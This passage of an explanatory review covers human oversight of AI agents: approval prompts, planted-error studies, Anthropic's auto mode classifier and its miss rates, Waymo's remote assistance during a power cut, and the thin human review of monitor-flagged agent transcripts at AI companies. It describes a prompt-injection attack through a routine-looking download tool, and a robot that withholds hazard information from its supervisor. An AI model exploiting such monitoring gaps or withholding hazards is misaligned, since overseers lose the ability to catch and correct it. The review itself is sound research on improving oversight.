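In a randomized trial for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete tasks with a Python library they hadn't used before. Only half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library, without AI.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations, which is fairly large for a study of this kind. The difference was greatest on questions about debugging. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. People who worked without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them, which may be how they learned to debug.

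Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who asked it for explanations or asked it conceptual questions tended to score 65% or more, while those who left the work to it tended to score below 40%. Participants chose how to use it, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions. The trial, a single session with an immediate quiz, is strong evidence that AI help reduced what people learned that day, but it didn't measure whether they lost skills they already had or whether the gap would persist.

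### What carries over to software agents

The times measured in driving don't apply to the database agent's supervisor. They depend on how fast someone can look up, find the wheel and respond to a road directly in front of them. The supervisor may have until seven o'clock, but she has to gather what she needs to know from several hundred steps, a set of workarounds and two copies of the data. If the agent asked for her only at ten to seven, she would have 60 times as long as Regulation 157 gives a driver, and might still not have time to work out which tables are safe to use.

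The distinction between takeover time and the buffer after it does apply to these handovers. A supervisor might answer a request in ten seconds by clicking "resume", which would be an excellent takeover time even if she didn't understand the job. Designers should estimate how long she needs to reconstruct the situation, and have the agent ask at least that long before she has to act.

The supervisor of a software agent can often gain time, as the successful drivers did by slowing down. For example, she can forbid the agent to erase anything, then read the logs while it keeps copying. She has to block dangerous steps quickly, but this takes little understanding, and she can decide what to do next once she has read more. If the agent offered separate controls for these two tasks, she could respond quickly without rushing the second decision.

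The out-of-the-loop findings probably apply to software agents too, though less certainly. These agents usually select actions and carry them out, so they are past the point where Onnasch and colleagues found harm became most likely. A supervisor also has longer to lose track than a laboratory participant. But she can stop the work and study a written record, which the drivers couldn't do. None of these experiments shows how much awareness she could recover that way.

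Shen and Tamkin's trial is the closest to the work of a software supervisor, because she often has to debug when she takes over. Their participants used an assistant that answered questions. An agent that writes and tests a whole program gives its supervisor even less practice, so the effect could be larger, although they didn't test this. Documentation and a second AI system can supply facts she has forgotten, but she still needs enough skill to notice when an answer is wrong.

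Practice helps with some parts of a takeover more than others. Schnebelen and colleagues cite a study in which practical training made drivers take over faster but didn't improve where they looked. In Levendovics and colleagues' experiment, repeated runs improved awareness slightly and left takeover time unchanged. In a useful drill for someone supervising a software agent, she would take over a half-finished job with a hidden fault and have to find the fault in the agent's records before changing anything.

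## Approving an agent's work without understanding it

Supervisors approve software agents' proposals far more often than they take over from the agents. In the database move, the agent might ask at seven whether it may erase the old server. The supervisor's approval protects the company if she gives it because she has opened the new copy and restored a backup, but not if she gives it because she approved the last forty prompts. The log doesn't show which reason she had, since it records the same click either way.

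### Why a high approval rate proves little

Approving an agent's action without checking it can be sensible. Suppose one in a hundred of the agent's actions is bad, and that checking an action takes two minutes and catches 90% of the bad ones. Checking is then worthwhile only if a bad action would set the supervisor back more than 2/(0.01 × 0.9), or about 220 minutes. She can reasonably let the agent delete temporary files unchecked. By the same reasoning, she should check before it erases the old server, because losing the only good copy of the customer records would set her back far more than that.

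A supervisor can reasonably approve an agent's work without understanding it when the agent has a good record and the stakes are low. This approval adds no information about the action, so it does harm when someone else counts it as a check. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite other available evidence against it, differs because the supervisor had a reason to refuse and overlooked it.

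How much an approval says about an action depends on two rates. Let c be the share of bad actions the supervisor refuses and f the share of good ones she refuses. If a share b of all actions are bad, her approval rate is

1 − bc − (1 − b)f.

In the invented example below, two supervisors each answer 1,000 prompts, 10 of which are for bad actions. One supervisor checks the actions, and the other refuses 3% of prompts at random.

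| | Checks | Refuses at random |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actions refused | 9 of 10 | 0.3 of 10 on average |
| Good actions refused | 21 of 990 | 29.7 of 990 on average |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Bad actions among those approved | 0.1% | 1% |

Both supervisors approve 97% of prompts. The first supervisor's approval cuts the chance that an action is bad to a tenth of what it was, while the second's leaves it unchanged. An approval carries no information when c equals f, whatever the approval rate, so telling the two supervisors apart requires measuring the share of bad actions each one catches.

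It can be hard to tell why supervisors reject less of an agent's work over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced an AI tool for spotting blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, and by the second year they rejected 12%. They may have learned which findings to believe, or they may have started checking less carefully. Patient mortality didn't change, although each radiologist was reading nearly twice as many scans a month. That is reassuring, but mortality is too coarse a measure to show how many false findings they accepted.

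### What people check and what they miss

Researchers can plant errors to measure what share of them people catch. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) began with interviews of 12 regular users of generative AI about times they had accepted its output without evaluating it. Some had done so deliberately, because the task mattered little or they were in a hurry. Others realized they had not evaluated the output only when something visibly went wrong. One participant described long exchanges of replies such as "yes" and "this did not work, fix this", which look like supervision in a log but involve no thought about the content.

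The researchers then had 36 people each do six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it contained a silent defect, which broke a stated requirement but passed the automatic checks. In the other two a blatant defect made the checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants had to get the checks to pass before moving on, and the researchers warned them in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

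People readily recognized the visible failures. They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%). Few had skipped checking altogether, as the table shows.

| How far people got | Tasks with a silent defect |
|---|---|
| Did some check beyond the compulsory one | 65 of 71 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced a result that exposed the defect | 35 |
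| Realized that the result showed a defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more in other ways. The largest drop is between the first two rows, where people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent's code added up what a customer owed but ignored refunds. Testing it with a cancelled charge would reveal nothing, but a charge followed by an equal refund would expose the defect, because the balance should be zero. To choose that test, a person has to think about how the code might be wrong. In five cases, people saw a result that revealed the defect but misread it.

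Participants were usually confident when they missed a silent defect, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it, although part of the difference is the time it takes to make a repair. They spent 62% of their time not typing when they fixed the defect, compared with 43% when they missed it, presumably because they were reading or thinking. An employer who measured oversight by counting clicks and keystrokes could therefore easily mistake less careful people for more careful ones.

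More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. The six beginners fixed 17%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The defects were small and planted, and the share fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the 39% shouldn't be read as a general rate for supervisors.

People can miss an agent's mistakes even when they can see its steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of the web-browsing agent in Magentic-UI, each with 12 technology workers. In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of those, the agent had failed to find the youth price and estimated it.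 Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of them worked out the correct answer.

The second study compared three ways of summarizing finished work. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a cited summary linked its claims to screenshots, and a specification listed the requirements for the answer and the agent's assumptions.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
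|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 390 seconds |
| Cited summary | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each display came with different tasks, so the ranking is tentative. The participants' explanations are more informative, and those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A list of steps can look sensible even when the agent carried out one of them badly, and participants did worst on wrong answers with the flowchart, which put the steps first.

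For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the specification and compared it with the ordinary display. People judged 77% of answers correctly with the new interface and 73% with the old one. The published averages imply that they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. They found errors faster with the new interface, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they missed an error, they rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one.

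### Permission prompts and automatic review

The participants in these studies had minutes to examine finished work, whereas approval prompts interrupt other work, sometimes hundreds of times a day. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts. The company takes this as a sign that many people click by reflex, but the figure alone can't establish that, because most of the prompts are for harmless commands. Anthropic also reported that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which shows they are willing to object, although a plan gives them more to disagree with than a command that lists files.

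Anthropic has better evidence from an experiment in which it hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. The testers refused 143 of them, or 13.6%.

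Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a separate program called a classifier reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 937 of the commands, or 89.0%. The testers caught only six that auto mode let through, so having both review every command would have raised the share caught to 89.6%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, but testers who got through that many prompts may also have been quicker to approve commands from the start.

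By the earlier formula, approvals like these lower the risk very little. Suppose people refuse 13.6% of dangerous commands, as the testers did, and 3% of safe ones, roughly as Claude Code's users do. If 1% of all commands are dangerous, then 0.9% of approved commands are dangerous.

The testers may have been less careful than people working on their own code, since they had nothing to lose. Anthropic's announcement also doesn't include the share of safe commands that auto mode blocks. The comparison is incomplete without that figure, because a program that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones.

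Anthropic claims more generally that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. Only one other test compared the two. It looked at real sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. A language model graded the harm. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

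The outside tests involved no human reviewers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Auto mode missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without any review, so the result mostly reflects the models' own resistance.

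Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome because it sells the agent, and auto mode lets the agent work longer without a person present. The company reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. Anthropic chose the tests, paid for the experiment and published the results in a product announcement.

The programmer Simon Willison responded on his blog the next day. He accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't make them safe, and that auto mode is better. But he objected that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and that claims this large about prompt injection need independent confirmation. He also described an attack that he didn't think any version of auto mode could stop. In it, the instructions for a software package tell the agent to download model files before running the tests, and the download tool,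 which looks routine, steals the user's data. He would rather run agents where they can't reach anything valuable.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and erasing the old database server would be one. The best argument for asking a person there is that they may know something the classifier doesn't, as the database supervisor knows about the audit. The experiment didn't test this argument, because each dangerous command was recognizable from its text and the testers didn't need to know anything the classifier didn't.

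### When people combine private information badly

A person with private information can still make a decision worse. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with 227 professional radiologists, who estimated how likely patients were to have various chest conditions. The radiologists always saw the X-ray. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI's predictions, based on the X-ray alone, and whether they saw the patient's history, which the AI lacked. The researchers measured accuracy against the pooled judgement of five experienced chest specialists.

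The patient history made the radiologists more accurate, so their private information was useful. The AI's predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Confident predictions helped, but uncertain ones made the radiologists less accurate. This couldn't have happened if they had combined the predictions correctly with their own information.

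Agarwal and colleagues found that a combination of two errors fitted the data best. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own judgement, which the paper calls automation neglect. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own judgement, although both were based largely on the same X-ray.

An invented case shows how the second error can outweigh what the doctor knows. Suppose pneumonia has a 50% probability before anyone looks at the evidence. A shadow on the X-ray raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. The history mentions no cough, which divides the odds by three and lowers the probability to 57%. The AI then reports 80%, based only on the same shadow, so the doctor should stay at 57%. If she counts the AI's report as fresh evidence, she multiplies her odds by four again and arrives at 84%. Even if she gives the report only half its weight (on the logarithmic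 scale the researchers use), she multiplies by two and arrives at 73%, which is still too high.

In their model, giving the AI too little weight wouldn't have been harmful by itself, because the doctor would still have gained something. Some decisions get worse because of the double counting. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these errors, a hospital should give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. In the database move, the supervisor risks the same error if the agent says a good backup exists. If the agent got that from the dashboard she has already looked at, its agreement shouldn't reassure her.

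Other work suggests that these results are not limited to radiology. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people update their beliefs after AI advice, also found automation neglect. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* proposes that people have a related habit of averaging their own prediction with an algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't. People can therefore rely on an agent too much in one setting and too little in another, and general advice to trust it more or less would fix only one of these errors.

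A review cited in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) found that teams of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. But in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with a language model's advice scored about 10% higher than the better of the person and the model working separately. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) show that a gain can be guaranteed if the AI's errors are negatively correlated with the person's. However, a person and an AI that rely on the same dashboard are likely to make the same errors.

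An agent's private information can also go unused. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot about to pull an item off a high shelf. Its sensors show that the shelf bracket will give way, but its human supervisor can't see this. She puts the chance of such a hazard at 30%. The action is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, so its expected value to her is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, and she is content to let the robot proceed. Asking her would reduce the payoff by 100 and wouldn't change her mind, so the robot doesn't ask, and the stack falls. If both sides understood a request to mean "I have found a hazard," she would stop the robot. A request can carry that meaning only if the agent doesn't also send it for safe actions.

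### Whether supervising agents makes people worse at it

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the way companies build agents wears down the abilities that oversight needs. An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and its user has to check them all while pursuing her own goal, so she falls back on shortcuts. The paper cites *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), which found that experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The user also loses practice, as Bainbridge warned that plant operators would.

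The most original part of the argument is that careless approvals can make later versions of an agent harder to supervise well. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems with signals from users, such as approvals. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, those signals reward confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to skim. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever people approve work that they would not approve after careful review.

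Mitchell and colleagues describe this loop only as a possibility, and they base their argument on other people's studies rather than an experiment of their own. The testers refused less often over time, which fits the claim about fatigue, and programmers in the trial learned less with an AI assistant, which fits the claim about skill. The evidence that prolonged supervision makes people worse supervisors is weaker. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people who often delegated work to agents were no worse at finding silent defects than those who rarely did, although 36 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect. None of these studies measured whether training on hasty approvals made an agent harder to check.

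The paper answers three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The paper replies that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorize actions in a plan that is already running. The second is that better explanations will be enough. The paper replies that people rarely read explanations closely and may trust a wrong answer more because it comes with an explanation, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed. The third is that better-trained AI will make oversight unnecessary. The paper replies that training on users' preferences can't correct a fault that the users don't notice.

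### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Mitchell and colleagues list many remedies, most of which nobody has yet tried on people supervising agents. The other studies provide at least indirect evidence on four of these remedies.

Sending fewer prompts should reduce fatigue, but the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Fewer prompts would probably help more by making each one more likely to concern a bad action. Suppose a filter sends the supervisor only 50 of the agent's 1,000 actions, including nine of the ten bad ones. Nearly one prompt in five would then concern a bad action, compared with one in a hundred without the filter, so a prompt would itself be a warning, as in Tong's warehouse. But the supervisor would never see the tenth bad action, so this approach depends on how well the filter works. Mitchell and colleagues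 also suggest batching, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and shows all its changes together. That would suit copying the tables but not the erasure, which the supervisor has to review beforehand.

Another proposal is to have the supervisor record her own judgement before she sees the agent's, so that its answer doesn't anchor hers. In the database move, asking "What should happen to the old server, and why?" could lead her to mention the audit, which a yes-or-no question wouldn't. Recording her judgement first would not necessarily help her combine it with the agent's. In one version of the radiology experiment, the radiologists assessed every case without the AI and then again with its prediction. The experiment's overall results, which include this version, show no average gain from AI assistance, though the researchers used this version to rule out other explanations,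 not to test a remedy. Recording a judgement also takes time, and earlier research suggests that people may dislike systems that make them think harder. The method seems best suited to a few decisions on which the supervisor has facts of her own.

Showing evidence in place of the agent's rationale has mixed support. The specification display did best in the exploratory study, and participants valued its list of assumptions. In the controlled study, participants caught no more errors with the interface built on it. One possible reason is that its green ticks came from the agent's own account, so the supervisor saw a tick even when the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met. Better evidence would come from a source other than the agent and would look different if the work were wrong. For the database, the agent's software could restore 50 records from the new backup and display them beside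 the originals. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that an interface should also show which requirements the checks didn't cover, but they haven't tested this.

Planting errors makes it possible to measure the share of bad actions that people catch, which can't be calculated from an approval log. Anthropic's experiment used this method and avoided any real danger by changing only the text of a prompt. If a supervisor catches 10 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%, and planting those 20 errors at a rate of one per hundred prompts takes 2,000 prompts. A company would do better to pool results across a team. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers might use the results to judge people's performance.

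Planted errors may also train people, if someone tells them what they missed. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the next three. They fixed 28% of silent defects before this feedback and 51% after it. They recognized more of the defects, though they didn't check more often. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so practice may explain some of the gain. One participant also said the results had made him suspect a trap. The effect of a single failure seemed to fade quickly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, a figure based on six people.

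### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of AI systems classed as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarize it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and intervene. An agent that moves a customer database would probably not count as high-risk.

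These duties don't apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products, such as medical devices, that other EU safety laws cover.

Most items on the list describe what an overseer must be able to do, and a provider can meet some of them by supplying a stop button, a manual and a warning about automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules give little indication of whether people can meet them at each decision. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* had nearly everything on the list. They could read, run, change and reject the code, and the instructions included a warning that the checks were incomplete. They still missed three in five of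 the silent defects. To show that its oversight is effective, a provider would need to report how many errors its overseers catch.

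## One supervisor, many agents

A supervisor with several agents has less time to understand each one before she answers it. The company in the database example might move ten databases in one night and leave the same engineer in charge of all of them. How many agents she can handle depends on how often they need her, how long each request takes her, and whether the requests come at the same time.

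### How many agents one person can serve

Robotics researchers estimate this number with a measure called fan-out, which *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits to Olsen and Goodrich. If N is how long an agent can run unattended before its performance drops too far, and I is how long each intervention takes, then

fan-out = N/I + 1.

If each agent can run unattended for 20 minutes and each intervention takes 4 minutes, one person can supervise 20/4 + 1 = 6 agents. While she deals with one, the other five keep working, and she gets back to the first just as its 20 minutes run out.

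This calculation leaves out the time she needs to regain awareness of each task. If she has to read logs for four minutes before each four-minute intervention, fan-out falls to 20/8 + 1 = 3.5. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of people supervising drones, allowed for this by adding 5 seconds to the 33 seconds a pilot spent flying a drone by hand. Five seconds may be enough to locate a drone on a display, but an engineer returning to a half-finished database move would need much longer.

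The formula also assumes that the agents take turns. Six agents that each need 4 minutes out of every 24 keep the supervisor busy all the time, so when two requests arrive together, she has no spare time to catch up.

### Requests that arrive at random

Queueing theory shows how much these collisions matter. Suppose that requests arrive at random at a steady average rate, and that the time to answer one also varies randomly (with an exponential distribution) around a mean of s. If the supervisor is busy for a share ρ of her time, a new request finds an average of ρ/(1 − ρ) requests ahead of it, including any she is working on. The average wait before she starts on it is therefore

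W = s × ρ/(1 − ρ).

With a mean of 4 minutes per request, the waits are:

| Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 minutes |
| 80% | 16 minutes |
| 90% | 36 minutes |
| 95% | 76 minutes |

When a supervisor goes from 80% to 95% busy, she answers about 19% more requests, but each one waits almost five times as long. Part of the delay comes from the occasional request that takes far longer than average to answer. If every request took exactly four minutes, the waits would be half as long.

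The formula assumes that requests keep coming at the same rate however long the queue gets. That suits a large fleet, but in a small group, waiting agents don't send new requests. With the small-group version of the formula, six agents that run for 20 minutes on average before each request would keep the supervisor busy 81% of the time and wait about 6 minutes per request. Ten agents would wait about 17 minutes. On average, 4.0 of the six agents would be working at any moment, compared with 4.9 of the ten, so the four extra agents would add less than one agent's worth of work.

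Experiments have found a similar levelling off. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes a study by Olsen and Wood in which people directed simulated robots in a search task. Adding robots helped less after about eight, though Olsen and Wood expected that number to depend heavily on the task.

When requests arrive faster than the supervisor can handle them, she can look at each one less closely, the agents can wait, or they can act alone. If she is busy 95% of the time and halves the time she spends on each request, the average wait falls from 76 minutes to less than 2, so she has a reason to skim even before approval fatigue sets in. The agents may also have good reason to act alone. In the earlier ask-or-act calculation, asking was worthwhile only if the reply took less than 12.5 minutes on average. With this queue, the average reply takes longer than that once the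 supervisor is busy about 68% of the time.

Supervisors can reduce the waits by sharing a queue. If five of them each answer whichever request is next, and each is busy 80% of the time, the average wait falls from 16 minutes to about 2. But the free supervisor may know nothing about the agent making the request. Sharing a queue therefore works best for questions that a stranger can answer quickly, and robotaxi companies try to use their remote staff for such questions.

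### Who controls a robotaxi

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for its 3,000 cars in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 cars per person, although not every car is on the road at once and some of the 70 deal with collisions and emergency crews.

Aurora and Waymo described who controls the vehicle in letters to US senator Edward Markey, who had asked seven autonomous vehicle companies about their remote staff. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, wrote that its staff can only advise. If nobody answers a truck's request, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's letter describes a similar division. A car sends a specific question, a remote assistant typically answers within seconds, and the car decides whether to use the answer.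 The assistant then returns to a pool and may take a question from a different car next. Nobody watches a particular car continuously, and the cars resolve most of their questions before an answer arrives.

Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, as a last resort. Waymo has a tool that lets an assistant prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training. Zoox wrote that when its remote staff are too busy, it may offer fewer robotaxis, bring in more staff, or transfer requests to another centre. Offering fewer robotaxis keeps their number within what the staff can supervise, so the company doesn't have to accept hastier answers or longer waits.

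How busy an assistant is depends on how often the cars ask for help, as well as on the ratio of 43 cars per assistant. If each request took 15 seconds, for example, an assistant would be fully occupied when each car asked about once every 11 minutes. Outsiders can't calculate the actual load because, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, all seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene.

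### A wrong answer in Austin

A car that can reject remote advice may still follow a wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and sent remote assistance a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An assistant in Michigan answered "No," and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, without a crash. The findings are preliminary, and investigators have not determined the cause, so it is not yet known whether haste or a heavy workload contributed to the wrong answer.

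Markey's office argues that the incident casts doubt on the companies' claims that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but it is less able to reject an answer about the fact it was uncertain of. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the car kept formal authority over the decision, but the assistant had real authority because the car relied on the assistant's answer. Requesting help made the outcome worse here, since the car had already stopped correctly.

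### When every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request a remote assistant's confirmation that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

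In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. At about 5 p.m. the requests rose well above their usual volume, and replies slowed. Some cars stayed at junctions until an assistant answered, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

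Its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area during those eleven hours. Not all of these stops involved dark signals; heavy traffic and other drivers also caused some. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the remaining cases, which numbered at least 63 according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

Emergency workers had to wait as well. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m., and that one person was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire. The city says its records are incomplete because staff put the emergency ahead of documenting the cars.

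The queue formula assumes that requests arrive independently, but a single event caused many of these requests. A team large enough for an ordinary day can fall far behind in such a surge, even if its average workload is low. Answering requests in order may not clear the streets. Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of law and technology, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so particular cars may have to move first.

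Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about traffic lights that have gone dark, and a way to tell its cars that a region has lost power. Because the cars all lack the same information, one message to the fleet can replace many separate requests. Waymo says this also lets the cars cross junctions more decisively. They will therefore act alone more often, which shortens the queue of requests but leaves fewer decisions for a person to check.

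California rules adopted in April 2026 require autonomous vehicle companies to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and to direct cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The announcement includes no deadline for answering requests from the cars.

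### AI companies' own research

Companies that develop AI now face the same problem with far more agents per person. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a November report from Apollo Research, describes how these companies are delegating their research to the agents they build. The report uses "Handoff" to mean this gradual delegation across a whole company, rather than the transfer of a single task, and divides it into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions about it.

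Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Pistillo and colleagues explain that an agent "leads" when it completes most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise, correct its course and approve the result. These supervisors no longer make most of the small decisions. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August.

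Other AI systems do most of the safety review. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, a typical week looks roughly like this:

| Stage | Transcripts of agents' work |
|---|---|
| Total, as Pistillo and colleagues infer it | 50 to 100 million |
| Flagged by AI monitors | 100,000 |
| Reviewed by people, after more filtering and AI summaries | 50 |

People therefore review about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, and at most one in a million overall. For OpenAI, Pistillo and colleagues calculate that between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding runs went to human review. These figures cover dedicated safety review and exclude engineers reading the code their own agents have written, so people may still look at some of the rest.

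Having people review a small share of cases can be enough if the monitors pass on the right ones, but nobody has published how often the whole process misses a problem. The monitors may overlook the same problems as the agents they check. Apollo has tested the automated reviewers of both companies' coding agents by planting faults, but neither company has published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors pass on. Anthropic acknowledges that it didn't extensively evaluate its summaries and human review.

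Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws throughout the agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. American airport security similarly projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Apollo carries out this kind of testing, so it has an interest in the recommendation.

A surge could overwhelm these reviewers as it did Waymo's assistants. At 50 transcripts a week, reviewing 5,000 flags from one incident would take almost two years, although staff could presumably work faster in an emergency. Prompt review may not be enough to stop an agent quickly. In one OpenAI incident, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company didn't stop the run for another two and a half hours.

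Anthropic reports that its Claude sessions are idle, waiting for human input, around 80% of the time, though some of those sessions may belong to users who have moved on. Pistillo and colleagues argue that each step a company automates makes the remaining human steps a more expensive bottleneck, and that competition will push companies to remove them.

The companies say people still set the broad direction of research and make the important go/no-go decisions, such as whether to deploy a model. Pistillo and colleagues agree that companies have delegated decision-making the least. But they see early signs of change, such as an Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment and people only set the direction. OpenAI has warned that, without enough care, AI systems that build their successors could leave people unable to oversee research they no longer understand.

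All these figures come from the companies, which choose what to measure and when to publish it. A rising share of work led by AI doesn't mean that people have handed over what they used to do. If people kept doing 100 tasks and agents led 35 new ones that nobody would otherwise have attempted, AI would lead 26% of the work without taking over any existing task. But the share could be the same if agents had taken over important work. Access for independent checks has been limited so far. In the check that Pistillo and colleagues call the most extensive to date, redactions hid most of the decisive evidence, and a plan to examine how much computing power went to safety was dropped partway through.
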